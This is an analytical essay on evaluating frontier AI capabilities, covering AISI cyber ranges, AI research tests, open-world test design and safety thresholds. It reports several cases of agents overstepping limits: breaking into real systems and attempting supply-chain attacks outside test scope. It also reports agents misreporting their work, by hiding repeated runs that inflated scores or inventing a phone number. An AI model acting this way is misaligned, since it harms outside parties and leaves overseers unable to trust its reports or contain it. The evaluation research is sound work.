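Long chains like this magnify small differences in reliability. If the 32 steps were independent and the agent had one try at each, it would need 96.3% success per step to finish 30% of the time and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. Agents can retry a failed step, so these figures only illustrate the effect. With ten attempts per version, the apparent doubling could also be due to chance.

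Scores on single puzzles were a rough guide to performance on the whole network. gentic.news reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert capture-the-flag tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, while GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones twice in ten attempts and Mythos three times. The article on the newer Mythos version gives GPT-5.5 three completions, but the difference is unimportant in so small a sample. The two models performed about equally on both tests, but a reader who saw only the puzzle scores might have expected them to finish the network most of the time.

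AISI's earlier ranges still had a route that the designers had built in. They had made sure that each step was possible and led to the next, so an agent that got stuck could be confident that it had missed something.

### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a range without that guarantee that simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The work took five months. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, software that guards individual machines, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*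 (2026) says the aim was to test whether a model can find and use an attack path on its own in a network with "no intentionally planted route to compromise".

The agents were told only to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. They started with a connection to the network but no account on it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
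| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, so we can conclude with 95% confidence that it would solve this range at least 78% of the time.

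Leaving out the planted route makes a failure harder to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI couldn't have known whether the models were too weak or the network had no usable way in. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are informative only because the two Astra models succeeded. Evaluators will also interpret later models' results differently, since those 23 successes showed that the range can be solved.

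Other parts of the task stayed closed. The agents had one network to attack and one outcome to reach, and success was easy to recognise. AISI itself calls the goal narrow. A thief might have settled for a few research files from a less protected machine, so a model could fail the test and still be able to do damage. Although AISI no longer guaranteed that a solution existed, a model given a goal in what looks like a test may well expect one and keep searching for that reason.

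Even so, Zero Energy separated the models far better than narrower tasks did. The security company Irregular ran short challenges, each testing a single skill. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. The models seemed nearly equal on network attacks, yet one solved Zero Energy in every completed run and the other never did. The short challenges had become too easy to reveal the difference, much as the benchmarks built on single flaws are becoming too easy for the best models.

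Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This finding and AISI's may both be true despite the apparent contradiction, because targets can be hardened to different degrees and Zero Energy had some gaps.

### The help that remained

The largest gap was an accidental error in the range's router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had therefore supplied part of the route by mistake. The result is good evidence about an attacker who already has some access to the internal network, and weaker evidence about one who starts from outside. The models still had to get from there to administrative control without a password. That was presumably most of the work, but only a repeat with the router fixed could confirm it.

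Zorz explains that the network also had no security team watching for intruders and no human or AI response to alarms, although individual machines had automated protection. This omission matters because GPT-6 Astra had improved least at avoiding detection, scoring 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A competent security team has many chances to notice an agent that spends 15 hours or more experimenting on its network.

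Not every organisation has such a team. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which human testers from the US cybersecurity agency attacked two real critical infrastructure operators and gained control of central systems at both. One organisation detected and contained the initial intrusion, and the other noticed nothing. Two cases can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that a test without defenders is a fair model of some victims.

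The remaining differences from a real network made the attack easier in some ways and harder in others. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Both made the attack easier. The network was also small, ran entirely on the company's own machines and had none of the old, forgotten equipment that real companies accumulate. A larger network takes longer to search but usually has more weaknesses. AISI adds that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could each have improved the results.

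The prices suggest that the lack of a guaranteed way in would not deter many attackers. If GPT-6.2 Astra could find a way into only one such network in ten, and a failed run cost as much as a successful one, each success would cost about $1,700 instead of $168. Failed runs would probably cost more than successful ones, since the agent would have no signal to stop, but an attacker could set a limit. Even several times $1,700 would be a low price for a company's research secrets.

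### Agents that went beyond the list of targets

A list of targets limits what the evaluator scores, but it limits the agent only if the test environment enforces it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* covered four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. OpenAI has referred to a separate incident in which one of its models exploited Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and said that GPT-6 Astra was not involved. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report on agents that attempted exploits on Epoch AI's own website during another organisation's test. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, describes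 independent tests in which the model went outside its set scope. A score based on the planned targets would have recorded none of this. Yet entering a real system is in one respect better evidence of ability than capturing a flag, because no evaluator planted the weakness. The incidents don't give a success rate, since nobody chose the targets in advance or knows how well defended a typical one was. Failed attempts are evidence of the agents' willingness to act, but only weak evidence of their ability.

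### Inventing a training method

Evaluators also test whether agents could automate AI research. Owen and Bye (2026) point out in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that some leading AI companies say systems able to improve themselves could be extremely dangerous. Unlike a capture-the-flag challenge, a research task has no fixed target. There may be many good methods, some much better than others, and a researcher often can't tell whether a better one exists.

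Some tests tell the agent that a solution exists. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents compete in a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in as few steps as possible. They started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the best claimed result in the contest was 2,600, about 21% fewer. The agents had to find the improvements themselves, but they knew "that a better method exists". An agent that knows this has good reason to keep trying after repeated failures.

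Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, was designed around a method that the models had never seen. Owen and Bye's team asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a language model after it has learned from a large body of text. The technique had to beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. For comparison, the researchers used a recent human invention called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They reported what share of SDPO's gain the agent achieved:

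share of gain = (agent's score − baseline score) ÷ (SDPO's score − baseline score)

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO 60, for example, an agent's method that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain.

Sol's result is 35% on a generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably. The lower figure for Sol compares methods after similar running times and leaves out gains that broke the task's rules. Even that small improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. In a fuller report under the same title, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

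Both models claimed more than this. When they made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. The best of ten runs is on average about one and a half standard deviations above the mean, even if all ten use the same method. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up altogether.

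The agents could give up, and honestly reporting that nothing had worked would have been equivalent to abstaining. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent can't pass off a failure as a success, because it needs the flag to succeed. Here someone had to read the submissions closely to find out what the agents had achieved. A grader that accepted the highest reported score would have overstated both models' ability.

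### Models that already knew the answer

Before Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. For them, the task was much closer to one in which the evaluator supplies the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. It had even searched the starting code for the method's name. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments.

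Neither matched the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with an idea and carrying it out are both still obstacles. That seems right, and agents given a full description of a software flaw similarly often fail to exploit it. But Astra is also a stronger model than Sol, so we can't tell how much of its lead came from knowing the method. The researchers ran a better comparison with Fable 5, changing only whether it had the text of the SDPO paper. Even with the paper, it fell short of the published score.

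InnovationEval may also be a harsh test of whether agents can do useful research. So far it has used one human invention, which the researchers could choose because it had worked. The comparison leaves out the many ideas that human teams try and that fail. An agent that achieved 15% of the gain from a successful paper might therefore compare better with a typical research project than the figure suggests. However, achieving that 15% with a mostly copied method shows little inventiveness.

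*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a much more impressive result on a different test of post-training research. Its system automatically ran experiments on ideas that models proposed and used the results to guide the next round. This search found a method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for GRPO, a standard training method. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Beating a standard method is a different goal from matching a particular human advance, and an agent that can test many ideas against an automatic score needs less judgement about which to pursue.

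### Tasks with and without a checkable answer

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, which compare the two kinds of task more broadly. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. Public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and time horizons double about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

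Models did less well on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, in one task models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. A count of useful designs would miss much of that progress, because it stays at zero until a design is good enough to use.

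A checkable answer helps in two ways, and these results don't show how much each contributes. During a test, the agent can often try something, see whether it works and try again. Developers can also use automatic checks to train models on large numbers of similar tasks, which Newsroom America gives as a reason for the rapid gains in coding and mathematics. The tasks also differ in content, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of checkability alone. It is still consistent with Epoch AI's test of six models on real tasks from its staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, including the two models at the top of its index of general capabilities.

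The gap matters more for some dangers than for others. An attacker finds out at once whether an attempt to break into a network has worked, so good results on checkable tasks should carry over fairly well to hacking. A choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, so a 27-hour time horizon on checkable tasks is a much poorer guide to how well a model would choose one.

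## How an open-world evaluation would be run

AISI's Zero Energy range had no planted way in, but it still gave the agents one network and one goal. Most of the tests so far have removed only one restriction. An evaluator could remove most restrictions at once by combining methods that separate teams have already tried.

### Setting up the test

The evaluator starts by writing down the attacker's information, money, time, tools and any way of checking an answer. This description should be specific enough to build a test around, such as "a stranger with the public source code and $50 per attempt" rather than "a malicious actor". The plan should also state which claims a success would support, and the evaluator should finalize it before the first run. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep confidential registers of such plans, so that independent reviewers can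 check a sensitive design without making it public.

Next, the evaluator describes a population and draws test items from it at random. Carlini and colleagues came close to this with an internal Anthropic test. It covers about 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects, with one run on each of roughly 7,000 places where outside data enters the software. A result from such a set applies to a group of projects that anyone can look up.

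Evaluators then run the same items at several levels of disclosure, as in CyberGym, using a fresh copy of the model each time so that nothing carries over from an easier level.

Some items must have no right answer, and the instructions must allow the model to say so. Anthropic's agents could end a search by reporting that no bug existed. When the task is to identify someone from a fixed pool of accounts, these items take almost no extra work, because the evaluator can run each query twice, once with the true account in the pool and once with it deleted. On the open web, the evaluator can't remove every trace of a person, so the test needs volunteers who have left no trace online.

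The grader should credit any outcome that passes a check of behaviour, whether or not anyone expected it. In Anthropic's internal test, the grader places the worst crash the model can cause on a five-tier scale, from a simple crash to complete control of the program. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the third tier once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached the top tier on ten fully patched targets, using flaws that no answer key listed. Shi and colleagues similarly argue for testing whether a repair works rather than how closely it resembles the developers' own, because many good repairs fix the same cause in a different place. Their check also passed a few repairs that only blocked the crash, so an expert still needs to read a sample of the repairs.

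Finally, the evaluator publishes curves. For identification, these show recall at fixed precision for several pool sizes and several values of π. For agents, they show success against money spent, since the spending limit can change which model scores higher. In Shi and colleagues' end-to-end test, Gemini 3 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.5 at every spending limit from $1 (4.7% against 0.4%) to $10, but Opus without a limit passed Gemini's best score.

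### A worked design for finding vulnerabilities

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a stranger with $50 per attempt could find a real flaw in widely used C and C++ software. The evaluator draws 100 repositories at random from the OSS-Fuzz projects whose developers fixed a flaw after the model's training data ended. Each repository comes in two versions, one from just before the fix and a patched control.

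The agent works at three levels of disclosure. It receives the code alone, the code and the weakness class, or the code and the name of the file that contains the flaw. With five runs for each combination, the total is

100 repositories × 2 versions × 3 levels × 5 runs = 3,000 runs

The runs would cost at most $150,000 at $50 each, or about $60,000 at the average of nearly $20 per run in Anthropic's OpenBSD search.

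Software confirms any report with an input that crashes the program. Experts then judge a random sample of 400 of the remaining reports, which is enough to estimate the share of those that are real to within about five percentage points. At an hour per report and $100 an hour, this adds $40,000 to the cost.

The repeated runs matter because chance strongly affects the results. In HoF-Bench, Simecek and colleagues found that, of the flaws a model detected in at least one of four identical passes, it missed 62% in at least one other pass. But passes on the same flaw tended to succeed or fail together, so five runs on one repository provide much less information than one run on each of five repositories. With 100 repositories, the main result has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

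The published table could look like this. All the figures are invented.

| The agent receives | Any confirmed flaw, up to $5 | Any confirmed flaw, up to $50 | Listed flaw, up to $50 | Repaired flaw still reported | False reports per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 12% | 48% | 15% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Code and weakness class | 18% | 52% | 28% | 9% | 2.4 |
| Code and file | 33% | 60% | 47% | 21% | 1.5 |

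The first three columns of figures are shares of runs on the vulnerable version, and the fourth is a share of runs on the patched control. The last column follows depthfirst's proposal that evaluations include the number of false positives per confirmed issue.

A developer could truthfully describe this imaginary model as succeeding 12% or 60% of the time. Readers can also use the table to work out results for an attacker the evaluator didn't consider. If someone used the model to check many programs for a particular flaw in a known file, and one in ten still had it, only about 20% of the model's reports of that flaw would be right.

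One hundred patched controls are enough to reveal a model that often reports flaws that aren't there, but too few to rule out occasional false reports. Even if no run reported the repaired flaw, the true rate of false reports could be as high as about 3%. An evaluator who wants to make claims about rare flaws needs many more controls, and could save money by running each one only once.

### Pooling: judging only what somebody found

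The worked design counts confirmed flaws, but it can't measure the share of all flaws that the model found, because nobody has the full list. Researchers who test search engines have the same problem, since they can't read millions of documents to find every relevant one. They usually deal with it by pooling, as described in *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of a test of search systems for COVID-19 research. The organisers take the top-ranked documents from each chosen system, combine them into a pool and have experts judge every document in it. Most scoring methods then treat any document outside the pool as irrelevant.

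For vulnerabilities, the evaluator would pool every model's reports, merge the duplicates, and have experts judge them without knowing which model wrote which. A model's recall is the fraction of the real flaws in the pool that it reported. If the pool is too large to judge in full, the experts can judge a random sample. *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* (2016) builds on this approach.

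Pooling penalises new systems because a good document that no earlier system returned counts as wrong under the old judgements. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measured this effect by taking six families of search system and deleting, one family at a time, the documents that only that family had contributed. Across four collections, this put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order, with ten of the errors in one collection and none in another. Judging the new documents whenever a system joined corrected the order of all 19 pairs.

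The pool has to stay open, and the experts have to return for each new model. This adds work, but the newest models are the most likely to find what their predecessors missed, and they are the ones a capability evaluation is meant to assess. The extra work may be modest. For *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022), assessors judged documents in an old collection from five newer systems and 52 earlier runs that had never contributed to the pool. They found 158 more relevant documents, and none for 18 of the topics.

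The worst case is a pool with one contributor. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the answer key consists of the findings of Snyk's own scanner, so the scanner scores 100% on every type of flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 100% on several types and 0% on others. These figures measure agreement with the scanner and don't account for real flaws that it missed.

Even a wide pool leaves out whatever every system missed. HoF-Bench, which has 95 known flaws, shows how much this can matter. In the runs that included a short security briefing, ten models with four passes each found a combined 84 flaws. An evaluator who had only the pool would have taken 84 as the total and calculated the best model's recall as 77% (65 of 84) instead of 68% (65 of 95).

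### Capture-recapture: estimating what nobody found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Evaluators can do the same with flaws. Suppose one search finds 30 flaws and a second, independent search finds 20, of which 10 were also in the first list. The second search found 10 of the 30 flaws already known, or one third. If it also found one third of all the flaws, then its 20 finds are a third of the total, and the total is 60:

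total ≈ first search × second search ÷ overlap = 30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60

The two searches found 40 different flaws between them, so about 20 remain. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. Chapman's correction, a standard one for small samples, gives a total of 58 flaws, with a 95% confidence interval from about 40 to 77.

The calculation depends on the two searches being independent, and searches by two language models may not be. Suppose the program has 100 flaws, but neither model can recognise 40 of them. The models would still find 30 and 20 flaws, with 10 in common, and the estimate would still be 60. The three counts would not show that this was too low. If the two searches instead concentrate on different parts of the program, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

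Differences in difficulty between flaws cause a milder version of the same problem. In HoF-Bench, the median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, 63% in PHP and 31% in C. Two otherwise independent searches with those rates would each find about 50 flaws, with about 31 in common. The formula would estimate 82 flaws, when there are 95. Estimating each language separately and adding the results would fix this, but only for the differences in difficulty that the evaluator knows about. All ten models missed the same eleven flaws, nine of them in C, and no calculation from the models' reports would have revealed them.

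Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method where the true total was known. The task was to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken when the logs had lost some of the records. Two of the logs lost records in the same outages. An estimate based on those two had a 95% confidence interval that contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. When Theodoro instead compared the logs with a record of a different kind, the final state of the system, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277. (Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs because of problems with the data. Counting those as failures gives 269 out of 300.)

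An open-world evaluation could pair a language model with a different way of finding flaws, such as a team of human testers or the random-input testing that OSS-Fuzz does. They may still share blind spots, since a flaw deep in a complicated program is hard for any of them to find.

The evaluator also has to decide which reports describe the same flaw. Merging two different flaws makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Theodoro found that matching records by description when exact identifiers weren't available cut the share of intervals that contained the true value from about 95% to 89% in one setting and 40% in another. Vulnerability reports have no shared identifiers until somebody assigns them, so this could be a serious problem.

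Capture-recapture is still worth doing because its most likely error is in a known direction. If shared blind spots are the main problem, the estimated number of flaws is too low, so it gives a rough minimum for the true number and a rough maximum for the model's recall.

### Counting new discoveries

In a prospective test, which needs no answer key, the model searches current software, and its score is the number of previously unknown flaws that the maintainers confirm. Carlini and colleagues favour this approach because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported.

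But the count depends on much more than the model. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects by 22 May 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 1,726 (90.8%) real. If the same share of the rest were real, the total would be about 20,900. But the reviewed candidates probably weren't a random sample, and if they included all the real flaws, the total would be 1,726. Sending the firms a few hundred candidates chosen at random would have resolved most of this uncertainty at little extra cost.

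Severity is also uncertain. Of the 27 findings that had CVE numbers, 14 received a different severity rating from maintainers or independent scorers than from Mythos, and Mythos's rating was too high for 13 of those. Only one of its eight "critical" ratings was upheld. Carlini and colleagues had reported that their contractors gave exactly the same rating as the model on 89% of 198 reports. Maintainers may have given lower ratings because they know how people actually install and configure their software.

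Counting only the flaws that maintainers have fixed is worse, because the count measures the maintainers' workload. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI vulnerability research, compared several programmes. By November, maintainers had fixed 25% of the Anthropic reports that an outside firm had reviewed and 5% of those that Anthropic had sent directly. They had fixed 82 of the 87 reports from Google's Big Sleep, which sends far fewer. The programmes also differed in their targets and in the age and severity of the flaws, so the reporting method may not explain the whole gap.

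Comparing counts from different years is also risky. Lbath and colleagues found 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. As other people's searches remove the easier flaws, the remaining ones may be harder to find, and a later model may score lower than a weaker model did a year before. Evaluators can avoid this by running the old and new models on the same version of the code at the same time.

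A discovery count also needs a denominator. Lbath and colleagues advise finders to publish how many targets and reports each result comes from. Their ratings rely on precision, because nobody knows how many flaws a system missed in real software. Anthropic has published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased findings, so outsiders can later confirm that it had those reports at the time. If a developer published fingerprints of every candidate before anyone reviewed them, outsiders could also check that it hadn't left out the bad ones.

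### Cost, grading and repeatability

Open-ended tests cost more than question sets. When Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish an iPhone app, the single run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and the agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had finished its review. This suggests that better planning can remove much of the expense. Mixing models can also save money. In HoF-Bench, twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes of the best single model found 65 for $128. The cost of experts is harder to reduce, so it is practical to reserve the full test for models that have already done well on cheaper tests.

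Experts also disagree, and an evaluator can measure how often by having two of them judge the same reports separately and by slipping in some reports already known to be right or wrong. Who does the grading also matters. Lbath and colleagues distinguish results reported only by the developer, results with details others can check, and results confirmed by an independent party. Capability evaluations could easily adopt the same labels.

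Kapoor and colleagues concede that their kind of evaluation is hard to repeat and can't cleanly rank models, because results vary too much across a few runs and the internet keeps changing. They recommend publishing the agent's logs so others can at least check the analysis. These problems are smaller when the set of answers is open but the environment isn't live. For example, a repository frozen in a sealed container has no fixed list of flaws, but anyone can repeat the same search on it later. Searching the web for a person is harder to freeze, but the evaluator can save every page the agent opens.

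### Harm and containment

Some tests could hurt people. Researchers have to report newly discovered software flaws to the maintainers privately, at a pace they can handle, so Anthropic had professionals check its most serious findings before sending them on. To test identification, researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to be found, and ask some of them to write under a false name and try to stay hidden. Volunteers aren't whistleblowers, but the researchers could verify every answer, and the test would give the first recall figures for people who are trying to avoid being identified.

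Biology is the hardest case because nobody should invite participants to choose their own dangerous project. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend harmless stand-in tasks, which they would trust only after showing that performance on them predicts performance on similar tasks. An evaluator could let people choose among harmless projects, some feasible and some not, and see whether AI improves their choices. How well the results would carry over to harmful projects is unknown, and testing this directly can never be safe.

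Containment is a more urgent problem, since agents have already broken out of tests and into real companies' systems. Searching source code for flaws needs no internet connection, so the agents can run in containers cut off from other systems, as Anthropic's did. That removes the most obvious escape route, but Lbath and colleagues say it is still an unsolved problem how to contain a system that can find vulnerabilities in its own sandbox. Kapoor and colleagues suggest having a second AI system watch the agent as it works. Their own agent gave Apple a made-up phone number, and they noticed only when they read the logs afterwards. An evaluator who can't enforce the boundary shouldn't run the test, even if it would be very informative.

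### When a closed-world test is better

Closed-world tests are still better for tracking progress, because the items and grading stay the same from one model to the next. They are also better for isolating a skill. For example, Anthropic describes a benchmark built on 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Software checks for 16 abilities needed to build an attack, grouped into five tiers. Because the model starts from a known flaw, a failure can't be due to a poor search, and the tier shows how far the model got. If a model failed in an open search, evaluators couldn't tell whether the search was at fault or how far the model got.

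Closed tests cost less to run, so they can also be used to decide which models need the open-world test. If a model can't recognise a flaw in a function it has been given, there is little point in having it search a thousand repositories. This holds only if the closed test is easier, and it may not be if it withholds surrounding code or accepts only one flaw as correct.

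## What open-world results would change for capability thresholds

Capability thresholds describe what a model could do, or help someone do, in the real world, but most of the evidence on whether models meet them comes from tests that give the model part of the answer.

### The current thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, but a few weeks later it judged GPT-6 Astra by the existing definitions. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the ninth version since 2023. The table lists the main thresholds in both documents and some of the relevant evidence.

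| Threshold | Key wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Working attacks through unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Known flaws with the fix supplied, then searches for unknown ones |
| OpenAI, biology, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats | Four sets of questions |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Helping an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Four prediction tasks |
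| OpenAI, AI research, High | As useful as a "mid-career research engineer assistant" for every researcher | 41 known bugs and several optimisation tasks |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds" | Small planning trials |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | Able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Automated design tasks, among others |
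| Anthropic, AI research | Able to replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress | For the doubling, the pace itself |

All of these thresholds describe open-world abilities, but most of the tests are closed. OpenAI's 41 bugs came from real experiments and took its researchers hours or days to fix, but the model could assume there was a bug. The same evaluation includes six tasks that are more open, in which the model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour or a faulty training environment without being told what to look for.

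Anthropic's doubling criterion has no candidate set, because it concerns real research. It would be met if one year brought as much progress as two years would have brought before, plausibly because of AI. Clear evidence might arrive only after the acceleration had begun, so a doubling that Anthropic expects also counts under the policy.

Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The control groups in the recent uplift trials had a newer internet than either baseline. A trial could therefore find little uplift from a model that would show much more against the threshold's baseline.

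The frameworks also differ in what happens at a threshold. OpenAI's requires the company to halt development at a Critical rating until it has specified adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, and doesn't fix in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. An open-world result would therefore count as evidence in one of Anthropic's regular risk reports but wouldn't automatically trigger a pause.

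The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets its thresholds where a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". The company identifies the "main foreseeable paths" to such harm and works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, the version of 17 April 2026 still uses these thresholds and covers biology, cyber and machine-learning research. The wording is open-world, but the list of foreseeable paths is itself a candidate set. A model could lack an ability on the list and still cause harm by an unforeseen path. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its core tests as early-warning evaluations. Such tests can reasonably be closed, because they are meant to warn before the full ability exists.

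The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to run rigorous evaluations whose results hold outside the test, to work as hard as real misusers would to bring out a model's abilities, and to include open-ended testing. But the code also accepts question sets and benchmarks, and it lets each company define its own risk levels. It therefore encourages open-world evidence without specifying anything like a patched control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 document on meeting the EU rules, defines cyber risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Finding the vulnerable file is one of those barriers, and a test that supplies the file removes it.

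### Ruling a danger out

The usual argument for ruling out a danger is that the model failed even though the test gave it more help than an attacker would have, so it must be below the threshold. OpenAI's framework lets its Safety Advisory Group conclude that a model has not reached the threshold if the model's automated test scores stay below their marks. But the framework also treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on a model's abilities. A lower bound can't show that an ability is absent, so the argument works only if the test is reliably easier than the real task.

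A simple formula shows what that requires. Let s be the chance of success from the point where the test begins, f the chance that an attacker starting from nothing reaches that point, and r the chance of succeeding by a route that the test leaves out. If the routes are independent,

open-world success = 1 − (1 − f × s) × (1 − r)

| Situation | f | s | r | Open-world success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
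| The test matches the attacker's position | 100% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| The model fails the test but has other routes | 50% | 5% | 30% | 32% |
| The model passes, but the attacker rarely gets that far | 5% | 90% | 0% | 4.5% |
| The model passes, and the attacker can easily get that far | 90% | 90% | 0% | 81% |

The argument for ruling out a danger assumes that r is close to zero and that the test measures s correctly. The second row shows how badly this argument can fail when there are other routes.

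It also assumes that giving a model more help never lowers its score. OpenAI's retired protein test supplied predicted structures and five candidates, one of which would bind to the target. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 0.0%, as did a version trained not to refuse, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Picking one candidate at random would score 20%. Ignorance alone can't explain a zero, so Astra was probably answering in a way that could never earn credit, such as naming several candidates each time. A shortlist of similar, plausible options may have encouraged that. Astra's score was far below OpenAI's mark of 30%, but it is weak evidence that Astra knows less than Sol.

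Some tasks may also be impossible. OpenAI stopped using OPQA, an older test of AI research ability, partly because some of its problems could not be solved under test conditions. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, a perfect model scores 80%, and a developer with a threshold of 85% would wrongly rule out the capability.

Graders need to credit every valid outcome, and several don't. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser software, couldn't reliably trace a crash to its cause, which artificially capped scores, so it added an AI agent to check the cause. In ExploitBench, the benchmark of 41 patched flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, OpenAI gave Astra the description and fix for a flaw from 2023. Astra couldn't build an attack with it, so it recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to run its own code. ExploitBench gives full credit for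 running code, while ExploitGym would have counted the attempt as a failure because Astra didn't use the intended flaw. OpenAI reasonably treats the episode as a sign that memory inflated the score, but the attack would have worked on a target that still had the 2024 flaw.

The test items must also represent the real targets. Irregular's hardest tests include seven "Elite" challenges, and Astra solved none of them. Even if the seven were a random sample of real targets, a model that could solve 35% of such targets would still fail all seven about one time in twenty. Irregular reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. A developer who had only Irregular's result might have concluded that Astra was below the Critical threshold.

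For biology, OpenAI does rule out the Critical threshold, because Astra fell short on all four prediction tasks. On the task of predicting how well altered virus shells package their contents, it scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600, which is close to Sol's score. These tasks represent one bottleneck, predicting which designs will work. A well-equipped team might partly make up for poor predictions by running more experiments, so r may not be zero. OpenAI calls its marks preliminary and says it is expanding the tests to cover other pathways. Its conclusion seems reasonable for now, but it depends on whether OpenAI picked the right bottleneck.

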